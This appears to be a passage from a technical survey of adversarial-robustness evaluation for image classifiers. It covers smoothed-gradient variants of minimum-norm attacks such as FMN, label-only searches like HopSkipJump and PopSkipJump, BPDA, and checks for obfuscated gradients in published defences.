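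*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) defends against attackers who estimate smoothed gradients from a model's scores. It mixes the model with a second function that has similar values but differently directed gradients, and shows that this raises a bound on how long such attacks take to converge. Such bounds are usually upper limits, so a higher one doesn't prove that the attacks become slower. The theory also concerns estimates from loss values, whereas a white-box attacker can average backpropagated gradients.

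### Missing controls

None of these experiments applies smoothing to an adversarially trained model with reliable gradients, so it is unclear how much the extra computation would lower robust accuracy when the loss is already smooth. Smoothing could even weaken the attack on such a model, because it replaces an accurate gradient at the current image with an average of gradients at other images.

Eustratiadis and colleagues plotted the loss around an image for nine of the best models on RobustBench, to show what the loss of a model without obfuscation looks like. Attacking those models with smoothing would have provided a control, but they did not do this.

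Pintor and colleagues measured how much the loss varies under random changes to the input with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.001. The average variation was 41% on the k-WTA network, 2% on an undefended network and 0.06% on an adversarially trained one. This suggests that the adversarially trained network's loss has little fine roughness for smoothing to remove. However, noise with $\sigma = 8/255$ has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, and wider bumps in the loss could still steer an attack in the wrong direction without showing up in this measurement.

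Evaluators of newer defences often rely on indirect checks instead. *DRIFT* (2025) presents a random defence and plots its loss, averaged over 128 random passes, on a small square around an image. The surface looks nearly flat, and *DRIFT* presents this as a sign that the defence doesn't depend on obfuscation. However, the loss varies by only about 0.00005 across the square, and a saturated loss could look just as smooth. The plot also covers only two random directions of the thousands an attacker could follow.

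*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) tests its defence with longer attacks. Raising the number of PGD steps from 100 to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy only marginally, and random restarts made little difference, so the paper infers that the defence doesn't mask gradients. The WCA results show that this inference is risky. Taking ten times as many steps without smoothing lowered WCA's robust accuracy by only 3 points, from 61.7% to 58.6%, but adding smoothing then lowered it by another 21 points.

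## Adding smoothing to a minimum-norm attack

Pintor and colleagues propose using averaged gradients in FMN, but they do so in one sentence and give no algorithm. Eustratiadis and colleagues write that the averaged gradient can replace the ordinary one in any gradient-based attack. In PGD, that replacement is the only change needed. FMN also uses the gradient's length to set its first limits on perturbation size, and it adjusts later limits by checking whether the model misclassifies the input. An attacker who adds smoothing to FMN must therefore decide which steps use the smoothed loss and which use the original model.

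### A smoothed version of FMN

The following procedure illustrates one way to combine smoothing with a minimum-norm attack and is not a published algorithm. It starts like FMN, with no perturbation and a size limit of zero, and uses $m$ noisy copies per step.

1. Test the original model on the current image $x+\delta$, with no noise added.
2. Draw $m$ noise vectors $\eta_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. Compute the margin and its gradient at each copy $x+\delta+\eta_i$, and average them to get $\bar L$ and $\bar g$.
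3. If the original model has classified every image so far correctly, set the limit to $\epsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \bar L/\|\bar g\|_q$, or to slightly more than $\|\delta\|_p$ if that is larger.
4. If the model has erred before, raise or lower the limit by the fraction $\gamma$, as in FMN. Record $\delta$ whenever it is the shortest perturbation that fools the original model.
5. Move $\delta$ by a step of length $\alpha$ against $\bar g$, project it to the permitted size and clip the pixel values.
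6. Keep $\sigma$ constant until the first success, then reduce it gradually to zero.
7. Take the last steps with the ordinary gradient. Then test shorter versions of the best perturbation on the original model, and return the shortest that works.

In the earlier sine example, the search starts in the wrong direction without the second and fifth steps, but usually moves towards the boundary with them. The other choices prevent different errors.

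**The distance estimate.** The loss and the gradient should come from the same function. For the earlier margin, which drops from 1 to −1 at 0.1, the smoothed margin with $\sigma = 0.05$ is 0.159 when the search is at 0.09, and its slope is −15.6. These values give an estimate of 0.010, which is the true distance. Dividing the original margin of 1 by the same slope gives 0.064, more than six times the true distance. This example assumes that the attacker knows the smoothed slope, since averaged gradients would miss the jump. Using one function doesn't guarantee a good estimate, because smoothing can also move the boundary. The third step therefore always raises the limit a little. Otherwise the search could stall where the smoothed margin is zero but the original model still classifies the input correctly.

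An attacker who tests for success on the smoothed model measures the distance to the wrong boundary. In the reverse of the earlier ball example, the original model is right only inside the ball of radius 1, and the search starts at the centre. Smoothing with $\sigma = 8/255$ now subtracts about 3.02 from the margin, which is 1 at the centre, so the smoothed margin is negative even there. The attack would report a distance of 0 when the true distance is 1, so its result would no longer be an upper bound, which is the one guarantee a minimum-norm attack normally gives on a deterministic model.

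**The noise level.** If $\sigma$ never shrinks, the search can settle at the wrong point on the right boundary. Consider the margin

$$L = 0.5 - x_1 + 2\,|x_2 - 0.15|,$$

with the search starting at (0, 0). The nearest misclassified point is the tip of a wedge at (0.5, 0.15), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.522. FMN stops where the perturbation and the gradient point in opposite directions. With the smoothed gradient and $\sigma = 0.05$, that happens at about (0.517, 0.141), where the distance is 0.536, or 2.7% too long. That is a small error, but FMN's median on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST model was also only 2.7% longer than the best rival's in ℓ∞. Shrinking $\sigma$ too early causes the opposite problem, because it restores the dips that trapped the search.

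The final search tries shorter versions of the best perturbation, using only forward passes and no gradients. Halving the interval along the line to the original image ten times narrows it about a thousandfold. On a rough model, however, the line may cross the boundary several times. In the sine example, halving the interval from 0 to 1.2 finds the crossing at 1.030 but misses the nearer errors between 0.978 and 1.007. Testing points every 0.02 would find one of them.

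The attacker can also draw new noise at every step or reuse the same noise vectors. With reused noise, the search descends one fixed function, so its steps jitter less. But an average over a few fixed copies can still have dips that trap the search. In the sine example with $\sigma = 0.03$, 20 fixed copies leave dips about 45% of the time and 100 copies about 2%. With new noise and 20 copies, the gradient estimate has the wrong sign at 12% of steps, but these errors change from step to step, so they can't trap the search permanently.

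### Success on a random model

For a model that draws random numbers at each pass, the attacker first has to define the minimum distance. One definition is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the input at least half the time. A single test can't show that a perturbation does this, and earlier examples showed that one lucky draw can ruin an FMN run.

Suppose the attacker runs the model 20 times on each candidate and requires at least 11 errors. An image that the model misclassifies 1% of the time passes with a probability of about $10^{-17}$. One that it misclassifies 30% of the time passes 1.7% of the time, so a search that tests hundreds of candidates will probably accept a few such images. In the earlier noise model, the error rate is 30% at a distance of 0.84, so accepting one of these images understates the true distance of 1 by 16%, compared with 70%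 for a single lucky draw.

After the attack finishes, the attacker should retest the shortest recorded perturbation with new draws. With a thousand passes, the standard error of its measured error rate is about 1.6 percentage points. If the perturbation fails, the attacker tries the next shortest, so the attack must keep a list of solutions rather than only the best.

The tests take a lot of computation if the attacker always uses all 20 passes, but most can stop early. Ten correct answers rule out 11 errors in 20 passes, so a candidate that the model nearly always classifies correctly needs little more than ten passes.

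### The cost

On a deterministic model, each noisy copy takes two queries and the success test takes one more. Plain FMN needs no separate test because its forward pass already gives the scores at the current image. The table compares the query counts, excluding the final search.

| Noisy copies per step | Queries per step | Steps with 2,000 queries | Queries for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain FMN) | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
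| 4 | 9 | 222 | 9,000 |
| 20 | 41 | 48 | 41,000 |
| 100 | 201 | 9 | 201,000 |
| 2,000 | 4,001 | 0 | 4,001,000 |

Forty-eight steps may be enough to approach the final result in ℓ∞. In the 2021 experiments, FMN came within 10% of its final median in that norm after 5 to 34 steps on all seven models. In ℓ2 it needed far more steps on the ℓ∞-trained and certified MNIST models. However, getting within 10% isn't enough to beat competing attacks whose ℓ∞ results differ from FMN's by 3% or less.

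A short run also needs different settings. If $\gamma$ starts at 0.05 and falls to nearly zero over 48 steps, FMN can shrink its limit by a factor of about 3.4 at most, even if every step succeeds, so a first solution ten times too large would stay too large. Starting $\gamma$ at 0.3, the other value that Pintor and colleagues tried, avoids this problem.

Smoothing only at the start, where Pintor and colleagues suspected that poor gradients hinder FMN, takes fewer queries. Twenty smoothed steps with 20 copies use 820 queries, which leaves 1,180 for 590 ordinary steps. If the suspicion is right, this should give most of the benefit of smoothing. It would help less on k-WTA, whose gradients are also unreliable near the boundary.

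Pintor and colleagues also list momentum among the improvements that FMN could borrow from PGD. Momentum needs no extra queries, so FMN with momentum is the minimum baseline that a smoothed attack should beat.

### Using more copies only where gradients disagree

Some images need many copies and others need one. Let $S$ be the squared length of the smoothed gradient and $N$ the average squared length of the error in a single gradient. In many dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the averaged gradient and the smoothed one is about

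$$C \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + N/(mS)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \approx \frac{C^2}{1-C^2}\cdot\frac{N}{S}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the direction is perfect, and 0 means it is perpendicular to the correct one. In the earlier example, where the sideways part is ten times as long as the useful part, $N/S$ is 100, so the attacker needs about 33 copies for a cosine of 0.5 and 426 for 0.9. If $N/S$ is 0.1, a single copy gives a cosine above 0.9.

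The attacker can estimate both numbers from the gradients of a first few copies:

$$\hat N = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|g_i-\bar g\|_2^2, \qquad \hat S = \|\bar g\|_2^2 - \frac{\hat N}{m}.$$

An attack could start each step with four copies and draw more only if $\hat N/\hat S$ is large. On a model with smooth gradients, it would then use 9 queries per step instead of 41.

Using $\hat S$ also improves the distance estimate in ℓ2. With $N/S = 100$ and 20 copies, leftover noise makes $\bar g$ about 2.4 times as long as the smoothed gradient, so dividing by the length of $\bar g$ makes the distance estimate less than half of what it should be. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat S}$ instead removes this error on average, although $\hat S$ is unreliable when $m$ is small.

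The sawtooth example showed that gradients can agree and still be wrong, so the attacker should also apply the earlier test that compares the variances of the losses and the gradients.

### DDN and PGD on smoothed classifiers

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) combines averaged gradients with DDN, the ℓ2 attack that FMN extends. The target is a randomised-smoothing classifier, so the noise is part of the model under attack and the defender chooses its level. Testing success on the smoothed classifier is correct here, because the attack must cross that classifier's boundary.

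The classifier's majority vote has no useful gradient, so they attacked the average probability of the true class instead. With $F_y$ as the original network's probability for that class, they increased

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m F_y(x+\delta+\eta_i)\right).$$

This loss is the logarithm of an average, whereas averaging the ordinary cross-entropy loss over the copies gives an average of logarithms. If two copies have true-class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, their probability gradients get the same weight in the gradient of the first loss. In the gradient of the second, the misclassified copy gets 90 times as much weight. Salman and colleagues explain that an attack using the second loss searches for an image that fools the original network even under noise, and they note that Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective.

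The distinction doesn't apply to FMN's margin, because averaging margins involves no logarithm. It would matter when smoothing DDN, which uses the cross-entropy loss.

The reported attack results are for PGD with 20 steps on CIFAR-10 models. With one noisy copy per step, the attack did worse than plain PGD on the original network. It became stronger as the number of copies rose, with no noticeable improvement beyond 128. The value-based estimate was reportedly "quite weak", probably because of its high variance.

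Salman and colleagues used DDN only to generate images for adversarial training, with 1 to 8 copies and 2 to 10 steps, and reported no minimum distances from it. They could hardly have measured any with these settings, because the perturbation size started at 1 and changed by 5% per step. After ten steps it had to lie between 0.60 and 1.63, apart from any cap on its size. Training with PGD or DDN raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58%. This shows that the averaged gradients were informative enough for training, but not that they led DDN to the nearest error.

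These classifiers would still be good for testing a smoothed minimum-norm attack, because randomised smoothing provides a lower bound on the distance. An evaluator could compare this bound with the attack's upper bound on each image to see how large the remaining error could be.

### HopSkipJump: finding the boundary's direction from labels

HopSkipJump needs no gradients or scores, only the model's predicted label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed it to minimise the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. It starts from a misclassified image and repeats three operations:

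1. Move towards the original image by binary search until the current image $x_t$ is just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Test $B$ random probes around $x_t$ and estimate the direction into the misclassified region.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the model misclassifies the new image.

The direction estimate is

$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t + r u_b)\,u_b,$$

where each $u_b$ is a random direction of length 1, $r$ is the probe radius, and $\phi$ is +1 if the model misclassifies the probe and −1 otherwise. Probes that fool the model pull the estimate towards them, and the others push it away. The full attack also subtracts the average of the $\phi$ values to reduce the variance. In ℓ∞ it uses only the sign of each entry of $v$.

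Chen and colleagues start with 100 probes and raise the number in proportion to the square root of the iteration number. The probe radius is the current distance from the original image divided by $d$. For a CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 0.5, the radius is about 0.00016, while loss smoothing with $\sigma = 8/255$ uses noise vectors of length 1.74. Both methods average over random perturbations, but HopSkipJump's probes measure the local slope of the boundary and are far too short to smooth out ripples in the loss.

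On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack, an earlier label-only method, reached 2.78, 2.34 and 0.27 at the same query counts. On an undefended MNIST network, HopSkipJump's medians after 20,000 queries were 1.48 in ℓ2 and 0.136 in ℓ∞. FMN's were 1.41 and 0.134 on a different undefended MNIST network. The comparison is therefore loose, but it suggests that an attack using only labels can get almost as close to the original image as one using gradients, with about ten times as many queries.

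Chen and colleagues also attacked three defended MNIST models. On the model with defensive distillation, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of images at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.3 with 1,000 queries, and on 99% with 50,000. This result has little bearing on FMN, which avoids the problem with distillation by using raw scores.

The result on the ℓ∞-trained model from Mądry's group is more relevant because that model has flat regions. With perturbations of size 0.3, HopSkipJump fooled it on 11.0% of 1,000 correctly classified images using 50,000 queries, while an iterative gradient attack similar to PGD fooled it on 7.4%. The flat regions may therefore have lowered the gradient attack's success rate by a few points. But the model's accuracy under HopSkipJump, 87.6%, is practically the same as the 88.0% from the best evaluation that Pintor and colleagues cite, so this label-only search also found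 no large group of hidden adversarial examples.

Where every gradient is zero, FMN can fall back on HopSkipJump's estimate of the direction, but only if the search has reached the decision boundary. Away from the boundary, all the probes get the same label, so the estimate contains no information.

### PopSkipJump: the same search on a noisy model

HopSkipJump's binary search relies on every answer being correct. For an MNIST image in ℓ2, the search takes about 15 tests. If 5% of the answers are wrong, more than half of the searches contain at least one error, and a single error can put the current image far from the boundary.

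Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) adapted the attack to such models in *PopSkipJump*, but only for ℓ2. They first measured the damage on MNIST by changing a share of the labels at random. The table gives median distances divided by the square root of the number of pixels.

| Labels changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, 3 votes per test | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
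| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Voting helped, but it used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and still gave longer distances at both noise levels.

PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical model of the line between the current image and the original. It assumes that the probability of the true class rises along the line in an S-shaped curve whose centre, steepness and background noise are unknown. The attack tests the point that should reveal most about these three numbers, updates its estimates and repeats. It stops when ten more tests on the line would save no more than ten probes in the next operation.

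The attack then calculates how many probes it needs to estimate the direction as accurately as HopSkipJump would on a deterministic model:

$$n \approx \frac{C^2}{1-C^2}\cdot\frac{d-1}{a^2}.$$

This formula has the same form as the one for averaged gradients, with $(d-1)/a^2$ in place of $N/S$. The number $a$ measures how informative each label is. For a sharp boundary with background noise $\varepsilon$, it is $(1-2\varepsilon)\sqrt{2/\pi}$ at the centre. Background noise of 5% raises the number of probes needed by only 23%, and 10% raises it by 56%. By the same formula, an attacker who doesn't use gradients gets a cosine of only 0.14 from 100 probes on a deterministic CIFAR-10 model.

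Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also made the probes much longer, because the labels of short probes contain little information when the boundary is gradual. On CIFAR-10, the new radius is about 55% of the current distance. They chose it by running HopSkipJump on deterministic networks with a wide range of radii and taking one of the largest that didn't noticeably worsen the results. For the smoothed FMN, this suggests starting with $\sigma$ at about 1% of the perturbation's ℓ2 length near the boundary, or 0.005 at a distance of 0.5. This value is tentative because the radius was chosen on ordinary networks, for an attack that averages labels.

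PopSkipJump was tested on 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four sources of randomness: dropout, Gaussian noise on the input, random cropping, and drawing the label at random from the model's probabilities. It found adversarial examples at about the same distances as HopSkipJump did on the underlying deterministic networks. At high noise levels, it could need a million queries per image.

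They measure distance to the point where the true class and the wrong class are equally probable, much like the definition above that requires errors half the time. They argue that robust accuracy is unsuitable for comparing models with different amounts of noise, because noise changes accuracy even without an attack. They found the equal-probability point using the model's true probabilities, which an evaluator often lacks for a random defence.

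These results support treating success as a probability and using more tests where the answers are uncertain. They don't show that the method works on a rough loss, because the underlying networks had no defence against gradients. A rough model can also violate the S-shaped assumption, as the sine example does by crossing the boundary three times.

### Direct tests

None of the papers discussed so far tests FMN, DDN or FAB with averaged gradients on a model with obfuscated gradients. Such a test may exist elsewhere, but these papers alone don't show how much averaging would shorten FMN's perturbations.

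*SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2019) is not such a test, despite its name. It builds on DeepFool to find perturbations that vary gradually from one pixel to the next, partly because printers and cameras reproduce these better. It blurs the gradient across neighbouring pixels, then lengthens the result until it reaches the estimated boundary. In the earlier linear example, with a margin of 5 and a gradient of (3, 4), complete blurring gives (3.5, 3.5), and the perturbation becomes (−0.71, −0.71), with length 1.01 instead of 1. The method still takes the gradient at a single image, so where that gradient is zero, the blurred gradient is zero too.

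A fair test would give plain FMN the same number of queries as the smoothed version. A smoothed run of 1,000 steps with 20 copies uses 41,000 queries, enough for 20 plain runs from different starting points. The test would also need both a model with a rough loss, such as k-WTA, and an adversarially trained model with reliable gradients. If smoothing shortened the distances equally on both, obfuscated gradients probably wouldn't explain the improvement.

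## Diagnosing the cause and choosing other remedies

A minimum-norm attack can return too large a distance for several reasons, and smoothing addresses only some of them. A few quick tests can narrow down the cause before an attacker uses tens of thousands of queries to average gradients, and other remedies often take less computation.

### Indicators of a failing attack

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues define six tests. Two of them detect obfuscated gradients, and another detects searches that get stuck in poor local solutions. The simplest test computes the gradient at the original image and flags a problem if the gradient is zero or the software can't compute it. It flagged a distilled MNIST network that kept 95% robust accuracy under PGD. When the attack used raw scores instead of softmax probabilities, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

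Another test uses the earlier measure of how much the loss varies very close to the image. It draws $s$ random perturbations, computes the loss $L_i$ at each, and compares these with the loss $L_0$ at the image itself:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

Pintor and colleagues use 100 perturbations within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 and set the alarm threshold at 10%. Of their nine networks, only the k-WTA network and one that randomly transforms its input exceeded this threshold. The others stayed below 4%. However, their pseudo-code changes each value by up to 0.0005, which on a CIFAR-10 image gives a typical ℓ2 length of 0.016, sixteen times the radius stated in the text.

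This test can miss harmful roughness. In the earlier sine example, the gradient at the start points away from the boundary, but the loss varies by only about 0.2% within a radius of 0.001. A somewhat larger radius wouldn't help either, because the ripples never change the starting margin by more than 5%. Comparing the gradients at a few noisy copies, as in the earlier rule for choosing the number of copies, would reveal the problem.

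The test for stuck searches runs the attack with no limit on the perturbation, so any failure must come from the attack. FMN never has a fixed limit, so if it finds no solution for an image, that already shows the attack failed. The test can't detect a solution that is farther from the original image than necessary.

The alarm also does not indicate how wrong the measured robustness is. It went off for all six published robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested with APGD, and they judged all six evaluations unreliable. Yet in the later comparison of AutoAttack with minimum-norm ensembles, the ℓ∞ robust accuracies were nearly equal on similar models. One possible explanation is that APGD scales its first step to the size limit. With no limit, it may jump straight to extreme pixel values, where the gradient differs from the one near the original image.

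An attacker should also rule out ordinary mistakes, such as stopping the attack too early. One ensemble defence had 48% robust accuracy against PGD with 10 steps but 0% with 100. Pintor and colleagues call an attack unfinished if its last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in its best loss. In a minimum-norm attack, the smallest distance found should also have stopped falling.

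### The finite-difference check

A finite-difference check compares the computed gradient with a slope measured from loss values. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and a step size $\eta$, the mismatch is

$$\Delta = v \cdot \nabla L(x) - \frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}.$$

A large mismatch means that the gradient is wrong or that the loss bends or jumps within the step. Checking each direction takes two forward passes.

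The step size used to measure the slope determines whether the check detects a misleading gradient. In the sine example, the gradient at the start is +4, and so is the measured slope for a step of 0.0001. But the measured slope is −0.77 for a step of 0.03 and −1.27 for a step of 0.1. A check with tiny steps would therefore miss that the gradient points the wrong way. Larger steps, up to the size of the perturbation the attacker is looking for, reveal the trend that the search needs to follow.

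*DRIFT* uses this check as evidence that its random defence does not mask gradients. It tests a vision transformer on ImageNet images along ten random directions per image, with steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The median absolute mismatch is between 0.005 and 0.008, which the paper treats as small.

The mismatch isn't small compared with the slopes. The median gradient has length 1.67, but a random direction in 150,528 dimensions is nearly at right angles to it, so the typical slope along such a direction is only $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.004$. A computed gradient of exactly zero would therefore have produced a mismatch no larger than the one reported. The steps are also short. A perturbation that changes every value by the attack limit of 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 6, which is about 600 times the largest step. A more informative check would divide the mismatch by the slope and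 include the gradient's own direction, where the slope should be 1.67.

### Passing the checklist

Many papers on defences rely on a checklist from Athalye and colleagues, who listed five common signs of obfuscation:

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to gradients work better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks without a size limit don't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples.
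- Raising the size limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list of signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a defence with none of them as free of obfuscation.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), one of the random defences discussed earlier, as a counterexample. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. On a network trained for 100 ImageNet classes, the noise raised robust accuracy under PGD at ℓ∞ size 4/255 from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients over the model's randomness, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise.

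Popovic and colleagues relied on the clean checklist result reported by the defence's designers and did not repeat the tests on their own networks, so their counterexample is weaker than it could have been. Still, the checklist can't establish that gradients are reliable. Each sign is evidence of a problem, but its absence may only mean that every attack on the list failed in the same way. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack that uses averaged gradients, but note that this would not catch every case either.

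### One defence with 90% and 0% robust accuracy

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, describe a defence that later studies scored at both extremes. The network learns to be unsure about attacked images so that it can reject them. For a training perturbation $\delta$ and a limit $\epsilon$, the target probability for the true class among ten is

$$\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{10}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{10}.$$

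At half the limit, the target is 10.09% for the correct class and 9.99% for each wrong class. Even a slight error in fitting these targets would change the label, so the network can't be expected to resist attacks unless it is allowed to reject images.

Pintor and colleagues measured 90% robust accuracy on this defence using APGD at ℓ∞ size 8/255, and the attack without a limit failed on all ten images they tried. Scionis and colleagues measured 0% at the same size. This difference may not mean that minimum-norm attacks overcame an obfuscated gradient.

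The models seem to match. Both studies cite the same paper and used CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues report an error of 10.1% on unmodified images without rejection, so 90% is the accuracy with no attack. Cinà and colleagues tested a network from the same paper that also misclassified 10.1% of unmodified images, and APGD eventually made it misclassify every image.

But the minimum-norm attacks were not uniquely effective, because Scionis and colleagues also measured 0% robust accuracy with AutoAttack. AutoAttack used an average of 195 queries per image, about as many as a single 100-step run of APGD, its first component. APGD therefore probably produced nearly all the successful attacks in this study, even though it had left 90% robust accuracy in the other. The difference must come from how the researchers set up the tests.

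Rejection could explain the difference. Plain APGD lowers confidence in the true class but isn't designed to produce high confidence in a wrong one, so the network could reject many of the resulting images. The network also tends to have low confidence far from the training images, so removing the size limit may not help. This would be consistent with neither the zero-gradient alarm nor the unstable-loss alarm being triggered. However, Pintor and colleagues don't mention rejection, and an error in connecting the attack to the network could also have produced the 90%.

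Even with rejection, 90% would be far too high. Stutz and colleagues attacked the network by maximising its confidence in a wrong class, and measured an error of 68.4% on accepted images with perturbations of ℓ∞ size 0.03. The concern about the unlimited attack was therefore justified, but the case provides no evidence about smoothing or the advantages of minimum-norm attacks.

### A flat start: following the boundary

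If the gradient is zero near the original image but useful near the boundary, the attacker can start at the boundary. The Brendel–Bethge attack works as follows:

1. Take an image that the model misclassifies, such as a test image from another class.
2. Search along the line to the original image until the current image $z$ is close to the boundary.
3. Compute the margin $L$ and its gradient $g$ at $z$.
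4. Choose the step $s$ that brings $z$ as close as possible to the original, subject to $g \cdot s = -L$, $\|s\|_2 \le r$ and valid pixel values.
5. Take the step and repeat, reducing $r$ when progress requires shorter steps.

The equation in the fourth instruction keeps the search on the estimated boundary. The limit $r$ keeps the step small enough that the linear estimate should still be accurate.

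In the earlier example with the linear margin $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 1.3$ and the original image at (0.9, 0.9), an attack that starts from the misclassified point (0, 0) never needs the gradient at the original image. Its line search reaches the boundary at about (0.186, 0.186), an ℓ2 distance of 1.010 from the original. With $r = 0.05$, three steps along the boundary then lead to the nearest point, (0.3, 0.1), at a distance of 1.

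This attack compared well with FMN on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST model in 2021, but Cinà and colleagues later found it among the five worst in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Their query counts suggest that the implementation often failed before it could follow the boundary. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 5.4% of images in ℓ2, but the network misclassifies 5.2% without any attack. It used 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient and probably spent its queries looking for a starting image.

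The same implementation did compute gradients on the network from Stutz and colleagues, and it succeeded on 92% of images in ℓ∞. Cinà and colleagues also found that the original implementation crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point. An attacker should therefore supply the starting images and check that they are misclassified. FMN can also start from these images, but it may stop if it shrinks the perturbation back into a flat region.

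Starting an attack away from the original image isn't always better. Stutz and colleagues found the original image to be an effective starting point for attacking their defence. The defence's training makes the model's output almost flat near the edge of the permitted region, where nearly every random ℓ∞ start lies. The attacker therefore needs to know where the output is flat before choosing a starting point.

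HopSkipJump also follows the boundary, but without gradients. It is a better choice if the gradient is useless even there.

### A non-differentiable part: BPDA

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is the usual remedy when one component of a model blocks the gradient. Let $c$ be that component and $h$ a differentiable function with similar outputs. The attacker runs the real component on the forward pass but uses the derivative of $h$ on the backward pass:

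$$\nabla_x L(c(x)) \approx J_h(x)^\top\, \nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z=c(x)},$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$. If the component's output resembles its input, as with image compression, the simplest choice is $h(x) = x$. The backward pass then skips the component.

Suppose a defence rounds its single input to one decimal place and then computes the margin $1.1 - 2z$ from the rounded value $z$. At $x = 0.47$, $z$ is 0.5 and the margin is 0.1, but the gradient through the rounding is zero. BPDA substitutes a gradient of −2, which gives a distance estimate of 0.05. Moving to 0.52 leaves the margin unchanged, since 0.52 also rounds to 0.5. FMN then raises its limit on the perturbation size by another 0.05 and reaches 0.57, which rounds to 0.6 and makes the margin negative. Shrinking the perturbation brings it close to the true distance of 0.08. The substitute gradient only has to provide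 a direction and a rough distance estimate, because FMN tests each perturbed input on the real model.

Pintor and colleagues used BPDA on a network defended by image compression and an extra layer that misdirects gradients. Adversarial images made with APGD against the undefended network left the defended one with 51% or 70% robust accuracy, depending on the loss. BPDA, combined with PGD and a better loss, reduced this to about 1%. In the rounding example, averaging exact gradients would still have given zero.

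BPDA can weaken an attack when the true gradient is available. The filters in *DRIFT* are differentiable, and an attack that averaged their exact gradients reduced robust accuracy to 53.8% on one ImageNet network. With BPDA, the same attack reduced it only to 60.2%. BPDA also weakened the attack on the other three networks, presumably because replacing the filters' derivatives discarded useful information.

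### Poor local solutions: restarts, classes and losses

A search can stop at a distant part of the boundary even when the gradients are accurate. Restarting it or using different target classes or losses lets it follow other paths.

APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues built from APGD and FMN's rules for the size limit, also adapts its step size. It changes the step size in proportion to the limit, and at fixed checkpoints it can halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example so far. FMN's step size follows a preset curve whether or not the search is making progress.

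Scionis and colleagues chose their attack combinations by improvement per query, so the query allocation shows which methods were effective. In ℓ∞, random restarts received 8,700 of the 12,000 queries and targeted runs only 100. In ℓ2, restarts received 4,000 and targeted runs 4,700. None of FMN's restarts or targeted runs was selected in ℓ∞. These results depend on the other attacks in the pool, so they don't show that restarting FMN is useless by itself.

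The loss can matter more than the number of restarts. The next table shows robust accuracy under two versions of APGD in tests by Pintor and colleagues. One version uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the difference-of-logits ratio, which divides a margin by a gap between scores. The two detectors reject images that show signs of an attack.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Difference-of-logits ratio |
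|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes in the output | 3% | 68% |
| Deep Neural Rejection, a detector with a rejection class | 2% | 20% |

Distillation makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Deep Neural Rejection often gives all classes nearly equal scores, so the ratio's denominator is close to zero. ALMA also divides its margin by a gap between scores and could have the same problem. FMN's margin avoids both problems, but if the model can reject images, the attacker must also include the rejection rule in the loss.

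Restarts are most useful when individual runs give different results. Stutz and colleagues tested their defence on a network that classifies images of house numbers. The best single run produced an error of 23.6%, while keeping the strongest result for each image from 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the error rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%, so one run was nearly enough.

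But restarts use up queries that a longer run may need. One software library starts APGD five times by default instead of once. In the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, this exhausted the query budget before the attack could try smaller perturbations, and its ℓ1 score was 26% instead of 91%.

Tuning FMN is another option, and it greatly reduced the ℓ2 distances on the certified MNIST model. But keeping the best of 12 runs takes 24,000 queries per image, twice as many as the largest ensemble uses. Cinà et al. and Scionis et al. both ran FMN with default settings, so their results don't show how a tuned FMN compares with APGDmin. A reasonable first step is to vary the step size and $\gamma$ on a small sample, then use the best setting for the remaining images.

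### Gradients without information

If gradients contain no useful information anywhere, an attacker can search using only the model's output scores or labels. RobustBench flags an evaluation as suspect if the gradient-free Square attack finds lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that this check can miss flawed evaluations, because finding adversarial examples is harder without gradients.

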